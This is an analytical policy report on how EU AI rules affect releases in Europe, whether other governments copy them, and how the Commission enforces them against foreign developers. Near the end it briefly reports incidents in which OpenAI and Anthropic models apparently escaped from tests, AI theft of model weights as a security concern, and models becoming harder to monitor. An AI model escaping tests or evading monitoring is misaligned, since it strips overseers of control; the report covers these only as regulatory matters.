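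A developer can also launch in Europe without a particular feature. The European version then differs from the one offered elsewhere, so a rule about that feature has no effect abroad, although any duties on the underlying model still apply.

Developers of downloadable models can also use a licence that gives Europeans no right to use the model. The rule then neither improves the model nor keeps the file out of Europe.

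If a company left the EU market entirely, the EU would lose its power over the company, including any influence on what it sells elsewhere. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all still do business in the EU.

### 375 releases in eight years

For *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), John Lidiard and other researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) listed 375 language model releases by those four companies between June 2018 and May 2026. They checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the US, or not at all, and looked in public sources for the most likely reason.

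The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). The total of about 67 is close to the 68 cases whose causes the researchers examined, so a model delayed or withheld in both places probably counts twice.

Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The other three companies must therefore average below 11% in the EU, and their typical customer would seldom have noticed a gap.

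A simple count gives a minor model the same weight as a flagship, so the researchers also checked access to whichever model ranked highest at the time. People in the UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model. The EU delay they report was for Claude 3 Opus, and it affected chat users but not companies building on the model.

Delays have generally become rarer. The researchers found no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 that came late to the EU or the UK. They suggest this is because the companies had grown from research groups into businesses with proper legal departments and more reason to sell widely, and because European regulators had explained more clearly how privacy law applies to language models. Developers released some 2026 models only to selected organisations, and US security policy restricted access to other models, but European rules did not cause those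 restrictions.

### Data protection and the AI Act

GovAI's researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. They attribute nine others to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. They would have to be wrong about at least 23 of the 56 for regulation to explain less than half of the 68 cases.

The main obstacle was data protection law, especially as it applies to training on personal data. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using information about identifiable people, which large training datasets inevitably contain. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced greater barriers than text-only models, plausibly because faces and voices identify people even without their names.

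Britain kept a close copy of the GDPR when it left the EU, yet it had fewer delays. The researchers think this is probably because EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify it. Google's Bard chatbot, for example, opened to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but reached the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection authority had asked Google for more information about privacy.

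The British figure also helps show how much the AI Act could have mattered, since the Act does not cover a model offered only in Britain. The EU's rate was four percentage points higher, or about 15 releases, and stricter enforcement of privacy law could account for much of that. The comparison is imperfect because EU law may also have caused some of the British delays. A company may treat Europe as one region and hold a model back from Britain because of a problem in the EU.

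The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any delay. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, after the data end. A developer worried about fines had little reason to hold back a model in 2025. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later.

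Still, delays became rarer as the enforcement date approached. If developers had expected the Act to make Europe unprofitable, some would probably have begun holding models back by early 2026.

The study's reliance on public sources is a more serious weakness, because a company that releases a model late in Europe would rather blame a regulator than admit that it wasn't ready, and outsiders can rarely check. The study has also not had formal peer review, though GovAI says its technical reports receive extensive feedback. It covers no Chinese developers, and it counts models, whereas most of the disputes of late 2026 were about products built on them.

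### The missing assistants of autumn 2026

In October 2026 the American radio programme Marketplace reported that three new AI assistants had launched in the US but were largely unavailable in the EU: Apple's revamped Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an antitrust think tank, linked the delays to the EU's strict technology laws. Those laws differ a lot, so where a company withholds a product, and on which devices, can help to show which law is behind the decision.

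| Assistant | Status in the EU in early December 2026 | Most likely legal cause |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Siri AI | Available on Macs; unavailable on iPhones, iPads and watches | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's dots | Reportedly available since 2 December | Perhaps data protection; OpenAI's launch note gave no reason |
| Meta's Muse | Reportedly still unavailable to consumers | Unclear |

In June, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* that it would not bring the new Siri to European iPhones and iPads that autumn, and it blamed the Digital Markets Act. The law requires Apple to give competing services access to the same device functions that its own services use. If Siri AI can read messages and make purchases inside other apps, a rival assistant may be entitled to do so as well.

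According to PhoneArena's *Apple says Siri AI will be delayed in the European Union* (2026), Apple argued that this would give any AI system almost unlimited access to a user's device, which hijackers could exploit to steal data. Apple offered to build an intermediary program, the Trusted System Agent, through which rivals could use the same functions more safely. Under that plan, Siri AI would have launched immediately and the intermediary would have followed in stages over 18 months.

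The Commission turned this down. According to InfoCom's *Νέα αντιπαράθεση Apple και ΕΕ για το Siri AI και τον DMA* (2026), Commission spokesman Ricardo Cardoso replied that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from introducing new products and that Apple had not developed a solution that complied with the law. The law does not ban Siri AI, but it sets a condition that Apple considers dangerous or bad for business. The Commission also had an obvious reason to dislike the 18-month plan, which would have given Siri a long head start over its rivals.

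Europeans have been able to use Siri AI on their Macs since September, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to Macs and phones alike, so neither law easily explains why Apple blocks the assistant only on its mobile devices. The DMA can, because the Commission has designated the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under that law but not the Mac's. The Apple Watch is affected because its version of Siri AI needs a paired iPhone that has the assistant.

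PhoneArena's writer instead took the Mac launch as a sign that Apple's real worry is customers abandoning Siri for Gemini or Claude on their phones. That may well be part of Apple's motive, but the Mac launch doesn't prove it, since Apple would have done the same if it cared only about security.

Some German commentary was more suspicious. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* called the DMA a pretext and suspected that the product was unfinished, partly because many languages were missing. German is missing, but Clubic's *Siri AI va pouvoir agir dans toutes vos applications* noted that French is supported, so language can't explain the delay in France. It can't explain the delay in Ireland, Spain or Portugal either, because English, Spanish and Portuguese are also supported.

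On 29 September, OpenAI presented its dots, agents that keep working on a task between conversations. They run on GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the UK, but mentioned no such exclusion for business customers.

Neither the DMA nor the AI Act governs a product offered in London or Zurich. All these places do have similar data protection laws, and an agent with access to someone's email and calendar handles a lot of personal data, so privacy law is the best guess among the three. OpenAI may also have wanted to start with fewer countries. It has launched several ChatGPT features only in the United States, including one that lets people text their dot, and EU regulation is not a plausible reason for their absence from Japan.

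The exclusion lasted 64 days. OpenAI opened dots to Plus and Pro subscribers in Britain on 2 December, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* that the rollout also covered the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Plus subscribers in America, who pay $20 a month, got dots on the same day, so only customers on the more expensive Pro plan had been at a disadvantage in Europe.

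Faisal also wrote that neither Meta's Muse, launched on 8 September, nor Anthropic's Claude Duet, released as a research preview in October, had yet reached European consumers. His article, on a small technology site, is weak evidence and does not establish why they were missing. Meta's record in the GovAI data makes it reasonable to suspect privacy law in its case, but the DMA and the AI Act's duties for model providers also apply to Meta.

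The GovAI method would have missed most of this. Astra itself seems to have been available in Europe, since in October OpenAI offered a coding feature that works with it to Pro users in all supported regions. A count of model releases would have shown no delay, even though Europeans could not buy the product OpenAI had built around the model. The fall in delays up to May 2026 therefore doesn't show that Europeans were getting new AI products sooner.

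None of these cases is good evidence about regulating frontier models before release. The clearest one, Siri AI, concerns a competition law, so a government could copy every duty the AI Act places on models without creating Apple's problem.

### Licences that leave out Europe

Meta has used its licences to withhold models from the EU since 2024. In July of that year, it said it would not release its next models for images and text there, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The terms of Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gave individuals living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the image models, though they could still use the text-only ones. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same exclusion, which covered the whole family because all its models could handle images.

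Both sets of terms made an exception for end users, so someone in Paris could use an app that an American company had built on the image models, but a Paris start-up could not build one. The terms therefore mainly hurt European software companies, whose American competitors could still sell to European customers.

The exception also means the terms offer little protection from the AI Act, because the Commission expects in its guidelines that a developer will exclude European use as well as distribution, and Meta expressly allowed some use. Meta announced its policy a year before the Act's duties for models began, so privacy law was the more likely reason for it. Privacy law had already disrupted Meta's plans to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts.

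Baidu's licence for ERNIE 5.5, from November 2026, reportedly excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea. The list suggests a broader concern than the EU's AI Act, because Britain has no comparable law on AI models, though the timing, three months after the Commission gained its powers to fine, would fit a response to the Act. Tencent, another Chinese company, had already excluded the same three places in its December 2024 licence for HunyuanVideo, well before any of the Act's duties for models applied. Baidu's lawyers may have copied a standard precaution.

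A licence that bans all use in the EU would probably exempt Baidu from a provider's duties. If the licence only denies rights to companies based in the EU, as Meta's terms did, a company based elsewhere could still bring the model to Europe inside a product, and Baidu might remain responsible for the model.

In either case, this kind of exclusion is the worst outcome for a safety rule. Law-abiding Europeans lose the model, but criminals can still download it. The rule also gives Baidu no reason to test the model more thoroughly, so nobody elsewhere benefits either.

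### What do the delays cost?

Business critics of European regulation think that companies that get new tools late also learn to use them late, and fall behind competitors in America and Asia. Rich Pleeth, who runs the logistics company Fin, told Fortune (2025) that strict rules had created an "innovation gap", and compared Europe to a pupil who is only allowed to watch the science experiments.

Lidiard makes a more modest claim in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, telling Markeviciute that policymakers should count delayed access as one factor when they design and apply rules on AI. That is hard to dispute, since keeping a useful product from Europeans is a drawback even if the rule responsible protects their data. The GovAI figures measure how often models were late, but not what anyone lost by waiting.

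The loss from a delay depends on how quickly products go out of date. If a better version replaces an assistant after a year, a 64-day wait takes up about 18% of its useful life. If people use it for three years, the wait takes up about 6%. Companies that can use an API from the first day, as with Claude 3 Opus, may lose almost nothing.

Sceptics can point out that most of these delays have ended. ChatGPT's video and screen sharing reached the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein some time after its American launch in December 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI unlocks video and screen sharing for ChatGPT in Europe*. ChatGPT's advanced voice mode also arrived late, and the title of TechRadar's *Finally, Europe can use ChatGPT Advanced Voice mode without a VPN* suggests that some Europeans had already been using it through a VPN, software that hides a user's location. Apple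 withheld its first set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, from European iPhones in 2024 and released them there the following spring. The new Siri is its second such delay, according to Stan (2026), *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*.

These examples support the view that delays are usually temporary, but they include only features that eventually arrived. Meta's exclusions applied to each model from its release day, and a model never offered in Europe has no delay to measure. The 11% in the GovAI study counts both late and missing models, so it doesn't show how long Europeans typically wait.

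The Siri dispute also partly resembles a negotiation. Apple announced the delay in a press release that blamed regulators, and its software chief, Craig Federighi, accused them of refusing "to engage constructively", according to Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*. Apple also withheld the assistant in China because of regulatory requirements, but issued no comparable press release. Within weeks, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, held talks with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, that iClarified's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU* (2026) described as constructive. By autumn, mobiFlip reported optimism behind the scenes and guessed that the assistant would launch in spring 2027, but Apple had still given no date.

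A company can bargain over a rule that really is costly, so signs of bargaining don't show that the obstacle is invented. But they make the company's first announcement weak evidence of how it will finally respond. Someone who counted Siri AI as a product lost to regulation in June 2026 might have to reclassify it in 2027, either because the product complied or because the Commission softened the rule.

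The dispute also hurts other businesses. Apple has begun to let developers connect their apps to Siri AI. Clubic notes that a French developer can build such a connection, but its customers in the EU can't use it on their iPhones.

When developers hold back products, they also put pressure on legislators. Markeviciute writes that the EU seems to understand that its strict data rules limit AI development, and that the European Parliament was considering changes to make them more workable. If these changes bring models to Europe sooner, legislators will have accommodated developers at least as much as developers have adapted to privacy law. The EU was also reviewing its copyright rules for AI, and she warns that a rigid approach to copyright could make the most advanced models harder to get.

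## Do other governments copy the rules?

A government can follow another government's rules in three ways. It can copy the text of a law and change little more than the names. It can borrow one idea, such as a compute threshold, and write the rest itself. Or it can treat developers who comply with the foreign rule as complying with its own.

Copying is easiest to prove when two laws share the same wording, because legislatures rarely write the same long sentence by chance. A shared idea is weaker evidence, since both governments may have taken it from another source, including the companies they regulate.

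### Five countries outside the EU

Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) looked for countries copying the EU's AI Act in 2025 and found few. She named only Canada and Brazil as drafting similar frameworks, though Canada's bill had already lapsed. Peru had passed two laws along European lines, but analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Norway is bringing the Act into its own law, but this is hardly voluntary, because as a member of the European Economic Area it has agreed to adopt most of the EU's single-market rules. After Bologa's count, in December 2025, Vietnam's legislature passed a law that sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU does.

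| Country | Law or bill | Does it cover frontier models? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Yes, from 10²⁶ FLOP, as well as "high-impact" uses | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least the first year |
| Brazil | Bill 2338 | Yes, general-purpose systems with systemic risk, as well as high-risk uses | Passed the Senate in December 2024; no vote in the lower house by the end of 2025 |
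| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Mainly high-impact uses; proposed amendments would have added general-purpose systems | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Japan | AI promotion law | No separate duties | In force since 2025, without penalties |
| United Kingdom | None | No | No frontier bill in the government's AI update of September 2026 |

South Korea's duties for frontier developers come closest to the EU's. A developer above the compute threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign AI companies must appoint a local representative, as they must in the EU. But South Korea uses the American states' compute threshold rather than the EU's, and its penalties are far smaller. Bologa puts the maximum fine at ₩30 million, or about €21,000. The EU's maximum for a model provider is at least €15 million,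 roughly 700 times as much.

Brazil's bill draws more on the EU's AI Act. It divides AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, and the Senate's version adds duties for general-purpose systems with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term. Bologa notes that pressure from industry had already weakened some of the provisions on high-risk uses.

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Two years later, its government had still not introduced a bill. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Japan's ministries can investigate misuse and give advice under the 2025 law, but they can't fine developers.

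### Why so few copies?

Many more countries have copied the GDPR than the AI Act. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) explains that these countries wanted to meet European privacy standards so that personal data could keep flowing to and from Europe. A country that copies the AI Act gets no similar benefit, because its developers must still comply with the EU's version to sell in the EU.

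The Act is also hard to copy. Bologa cites Ugo Pagallo, a law professor in Turin, who complains that it combines product-safety audits, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a single statute. Companies have to pay for much of this before launch. She adds that most governments agreed that privacy needed protection, whereas many expect AI to do more good than harm.

Most of these objections concern the Act's rules on how AI is used. A government could leave those out and copy only the short chapter on general-purpose models, which would burden almost no local businesses. But it would gain little. If Chile required the same tests for dangerous abilities as the EU, developers would already have run them for Europe, and Chile would have to hire specialists to read the results. Other governments may therefore be less inclined to copy a rule that companies follow worldwide, because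 their residents already get part of the benefit.

Bradford expected exporters to lobby for the EU's rules at home, but most countries have no frontier developer to do so.

### Three American states, one template

American legislators have copied much more freely from each other. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) opens with findings that explain why the state needs the law. One is that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become dangerous and require more legislation. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3261, contains the same sentence word for word. The next finding in the Illinois bill also matches one of California's, except that "the General Assembly" replaces "the Legislature". Illinois left out the finding between these two in SB 53, which mentions the California governor's expert report.

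Other matches in wording are weaker evidence of copying. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* defines an "affiliate" exactly as SB 53 does, but American securities lawyers have used nearly the same phrase for decades.

Illinois's SB 315, now law, draws on the earlier laws in California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine finds its definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to theirs. Its fines, reporting deadline and ownership disclosures follow New York's. Its whistleblower rules go further than California's. A large developer must send monthly updates to an employee who reports a problem and quarterly summaries to its directors.

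Illinois also revived the audits that California had dropped. A California State Assembly committee had planned to start them late so that the young AI auditing industry had time to grow. Illinois gave the industry two years less.

### How much of this came from Brussels?

SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both require a safety framework, a report on each new model, protection for unreleased weights and reports of serious incidents, and both address risks inside the company. These similarities could look like a de jure Brussels effect, since the Code came out two months before Newsom signed SB 53.

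In its findings, the legislature credits California's expert group and the frameworks that developers had already published voluntarily, and it does not mention the EU. The Code's drafters could draw on the same company documents, so the two texts probably resemble each other partly because they share a source.

The EU may have taken the idea of a compute threshold from the United States. President Biden's order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ that December. California later used the same 10²⁶ figure as Biden's order.

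European influence is more plausible in California's separate law on training data. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about the data they used, much like the training summary the EU requires. California adopted the law in September 2024, a few months after the EU adopted the AI Act. That timing is consistent with European influence, but worries about copyright and privacy were common in both places, so California may have acted independently.

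SB 53 could also bring in European ideas later through international standards. Large developers must explain how they incorporate these standards into their frameworks. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), the state's technology department must consider them when it recommends updates each year. Neither provision requires anyone to adopt a European rule.

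### OpenAI's request to California

In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with European rules instead of the state's own. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant once it had signed the European Code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He wrote that the Code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. He also argued that national bodies could run tests that a state could not, especially tests that needed secret information.

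The letter resembles the lobbying that Bradford predicted, but OpenAI's main motive was different. It wanted to avoid a second set of rules, whereas Bradford's exporters want their domestic rivals to bear the same costs they do. In a public post, OpenAI (2025) complained of a "patchwork" drawn from about 1,000 state proposals.

California would have given up a lot by agreeing. Its officials would have depended on the Commission, which could not fine anyone for another year, and on a Code with much weaker protection for whistleblowers.

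Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after the letter, without the exemption for signatories. The three states do accept compliance with another government's rules, but only with equivalent federal standards that state officials have designated.

### Has California overtaken Brussels?

Newsom wanted other governments to follow California. In his signing statement for SB 53, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he wrote of shaping AI policies "beyond our borders". Nine months later Pritzker signed the Illinois law, which the Daily Herald described as part of a push for a national framework led by the states. New York's legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act before SB 53 became law, but then rewrote much of it to match the California law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers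 that he withdrew earlier in 2026, according to Keith.

For frontier models, California has so far had more success than Brussels in getting other legislatures to adopt its text. Crowell & Moring says the three states have essentially created a national framework.

That success is less impressive than it looks, because the states share a language, a legal tradition and a Congress that has not passed its own frontier law. An Illinois legislator can therefore use a Californian bill almost unchanged. California's law also requires less than the EU's, which makes it easier to pass elsewhere. Where the copies only repeat SB 53, they add little protection, since people in Illinois could already read the frameworks that developers published for California. The main addition is the audits, which SB 53 did not include.

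Abroad, there is little sign of Californian influence either. South Korea's threshold matches SB 53's, but it also matches Biden's order.

Developers now look to California for stricter rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing for behavior such as attempts to break into computer systems. The company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, objected that such rules protect large companies from small ones, but thought the public might need them anyway. If California agrees to OpenAI's request, the company will want its rivals in other states to pay for the same monitoring, which is the motive Bradford describes.

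### What Washington can override

Congress could undo much of this by passing a law that overrides the states' rules, which lawyers call pre-emption. By early December 2026 it had not done so, and the Trump administration had tried to limit state laws by other means.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists federal attempts to override state AI laws. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would burden companies as little as possible. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is overridden where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither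 the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

Pressure can lead a state to replace a law without a court ruling. Colorado's 2024 act was probably the American law most like the EU's rules on high-risk uses. xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on notices to the public. EPIC said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements.

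On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it can't override a state law.

An accord that imposes no requirements probably can't replace a state law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois can accept federal laws, regulations or guidance documents only if their requirements are at least roughly equivalent to its own. They must also require audits as rigorous as the state's, a condition that California and New York do not have.

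The main bill in Congress has become more favorable to the states. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Fiefia objected to the three-year bar on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Trahan's November outline would instead make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. For example, if Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour limit, but a state could not allow 30 days.

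The November elections made a broad override less likely. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* notes that Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a floor. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is expected to chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable standards, mandatory incident reports and independent audits before release. Her plan would bring American law closer to the Code than SB 53 does. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that the executive order and the task force also remain in place after the election.

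Technology companies still have a reasonable complaint about differing state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting definitions and duties hit small businesses hardest. But the three existing laws for frontier developers are so similar that, for those developers, the complaint is mostly about what other states might do next. California and Illinois also seem to want uniform rules, since both bar their cities from regulating frontier developers' risks.

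### Exporting rules or learning from each other

In the 2022 Brookings forecast, Alex Engler expected the AI Act to inspire some foreign laws but not to become a comprehensive world standard. One of his reasons was that the EU would not write its detailed rules alone, because its standards bodies work closely with international ones, where foreign companies and governments also have a say. American developers commented on the Code during its drafting, which fits his argument.

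Crum goes further and questions whether export is the right way to think about how rules spread. He draws on a theory called experimentalist governance, in which several governments face the same problem and none knows the best solution. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems to work. Their rules may end up similar, or they may differ if the governments' circumstances do. Crum thinks the AI Act fits this theory because it leaves so much open. The Act sets out procedures and relies on later standards and codes. National authorities do most of the regulating of AI uses, while the AI Office regulates models.

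He also expects the AI market to be too fragmented for a single standard to spread, since customers can easily replace one model with another. This argument is more convincing for applications than for frontier models, which have few developers.

Evidence from the American states partly supports Crum. They borrowed selectively, and Illinois added a requirement that the others lacked. But governments can learn from each other only if they wait for results, and none of these states waited. SB 53 had been in force for six months when Pritzker signed SB 315, and California's first official review was not due until January 2027. Illinois legislators could see that SB 53 had passed and that developers had not left California, but they could not know whether the law had made any model safer.

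### Who gets a vote?

Governments that copy a law may also copy its flaws. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) fear that this will happen with the AI Act. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so its lawmakers based the Act on their power over the single market and built it like a product-safety law. Under such laws, risk is the chance of an accident multiplied by the severity of the harm. That works for a faulty lift but less well for discrimination or breaches of privacy, where many small harms may add up.

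Suppose hiring software unfairly lowers the chance of an interview by one percentage point for each of 100,000 applicants. About 1,000 people lose an interview, but none can tell that the software was the reason, and the harm to each applicant looks trivial.

Almada and Radu worry that governments short of technical expertise will copy the EU AI Act's product-safety approach even though their constitutions would let them protect rights directly. They also criticise the EU for pressing the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, to bring its AI treaty closer to the Act. Their objection applies less to the Act's duties for frontier models, because the large-scale dangers those duties address are closer to product-safety risks. Few governments have copied the Act so far, so most of the damage Almada and Radu feared from copying has not occurred.

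But the same problem can arise with any popular template. A state that copies California's definition of a critical safety incident will not hear about stolen weights unless somebody has been hurt. If a country copies the EU's threshold, it will adopt a number that European governments have asked the Commission to update.

Critics also object that people outside the EU have no vote on its rules. Bradford replies that the EU only sets conditions for its own market. Companies choose to sell there, and other governments choose whether to copy its laws. Engler similarly wrote that the EU's influence comes from the appeal of its consumers, not coercion, whereas Almada and Radu call that influence "soft coercion".

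Bradford's reply is fairly strong for governments. Britain and Japan considered the AI Act and chose not to copy it, apparently without being punished. A poorer country with no AI specialists has less choice, because it may be unable to write its own law. Its parliament can still reject or amend the EU's text.

The reply is weaker for people affected by EU rules only because a company applies them worldwide. A user in Nairobi did not choose the European market, and her parliament never voted on the Code. Without the Code, however, executives in San Francisco would decide the same matters for her, and she has no vote there either. She probably has little to complain about if a European rule leads the company to guard its weights better. She has a stronger complaint if the company removes a useful feature everywhere to satisfy European officials, because Kenya's government could repeal a bad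 law it had copied but cannot repeal a company's policy.

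## Can the rules be enforced against foreign developers?

A developer in San Francisco has little reason to obey a European law that nobody enforces. Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only ask providers of general-purpose models to cooperate, but the Commission can now compel them to.

### From a question to a fine

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documents the Act requires and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. Each request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

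If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, officials can ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. They can also require the developer to switch off any logging of their activity, so that the company can't watch the tests and prepare its next model for them.

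Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a model's provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider can offer its own remedies instead, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

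In urgent cases, the procedural regulation also lets the Commission order a provider to keep a model off the market without first opening formal proceedings. The Commission needs only an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act, plus a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A developer might well challenge such an order in court, because Article 93 refers to requesting measures, and the Commission wrote the power to order them into its own regulation.

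Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore a request for information or refuse access to a model. According to Mondaq, the 3% maximum applies to these failures too, and the lower figures come from a separate article on AI systems. Mondaq's account matches the wording of Article 101.

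Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court.

### The fine and the market

For a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20bn, the maximum fine is $600m. Losing the European market could cost more or less than this, depending on how much the developer sells there and how long it stays away. If Europe provides a share *s* of its turnover, the maximum fine equals European revenue for

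*0.03 / s* years

The table uses invented shares.

| European share of turnover | European revenue per year | Time off the market that costs as much as the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $600m | 1 year |
| 10% | $2bn | 110 days |
| 20% | $4bn | 55 days |

A developer that makes a fifth of its sales in Europe would therefore lose more from a two-month ban than from the largest possible fine. But if it spends half its revenue on running its models and serving customers, it saves that money during a ban, which would then have to last 110 days rather than 55 to cost as much as the fine. An order to withdraw one model would also cost less than losing the whole market, because some customers would go back to an older model from the same company.

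The comparison changes for a company with other large businesses, because the fine depends on total turnover. Google's advertising counts as well as its AI, and Christoph estimates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9bn. A small laboratory with a turnover of €50m could owe €15m, or 30% of its turnover.

A company that leaves Europe still owes any fine for its past conduct, but the fine can be harder to collect. American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties imposed by foreign governments, so the Commission would have to collect from money and property the company holds in the EU. A developer that still has European customers has much more to lose in the EU.

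### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents providers of general-purpose models, so he was well placed to know. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but this must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that they had gone out that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement that Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, published that weekend. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* mentions the post.

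Although the letters were titled "Simple request for information", the recipients had a legal duty to reply, because under Article 91 the provider of a model "shall supply" the information. By contrast, companies may ignore a simple request about the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, according to Mondaq. Euractiv reports that if a model provider did not reply, the Commission would send a second request, and the company would risk a fine only if it ignored that one too.

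One set of questions concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission asked how developers prevented people, or an AI, from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' advice and how they monitored models after release. She did not name the recipients but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. Other such developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

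The second set of requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. The Commission chose companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a preliminary step before possible formal investigations. Missing summaries are an easy place to start because officials can check for them on a company's website.

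By early November the largest companies had replied to the safety questions and the AI Office was analysing their answers, Virkkunen said in Lisbon. She added that the office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday, 6 November, about the incidents in which their models had escaped from tests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, the Commission had seen individual incident reports but wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their security and safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

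Accounts of the order of events differ slightly. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* was already reporting requests about the incidents in October, and Bloomberg's sources also say the Commission contacted the two companies that month. KultureGeek, a small technology site, says the Commission sent each company two requests and that they replied on 24 November.

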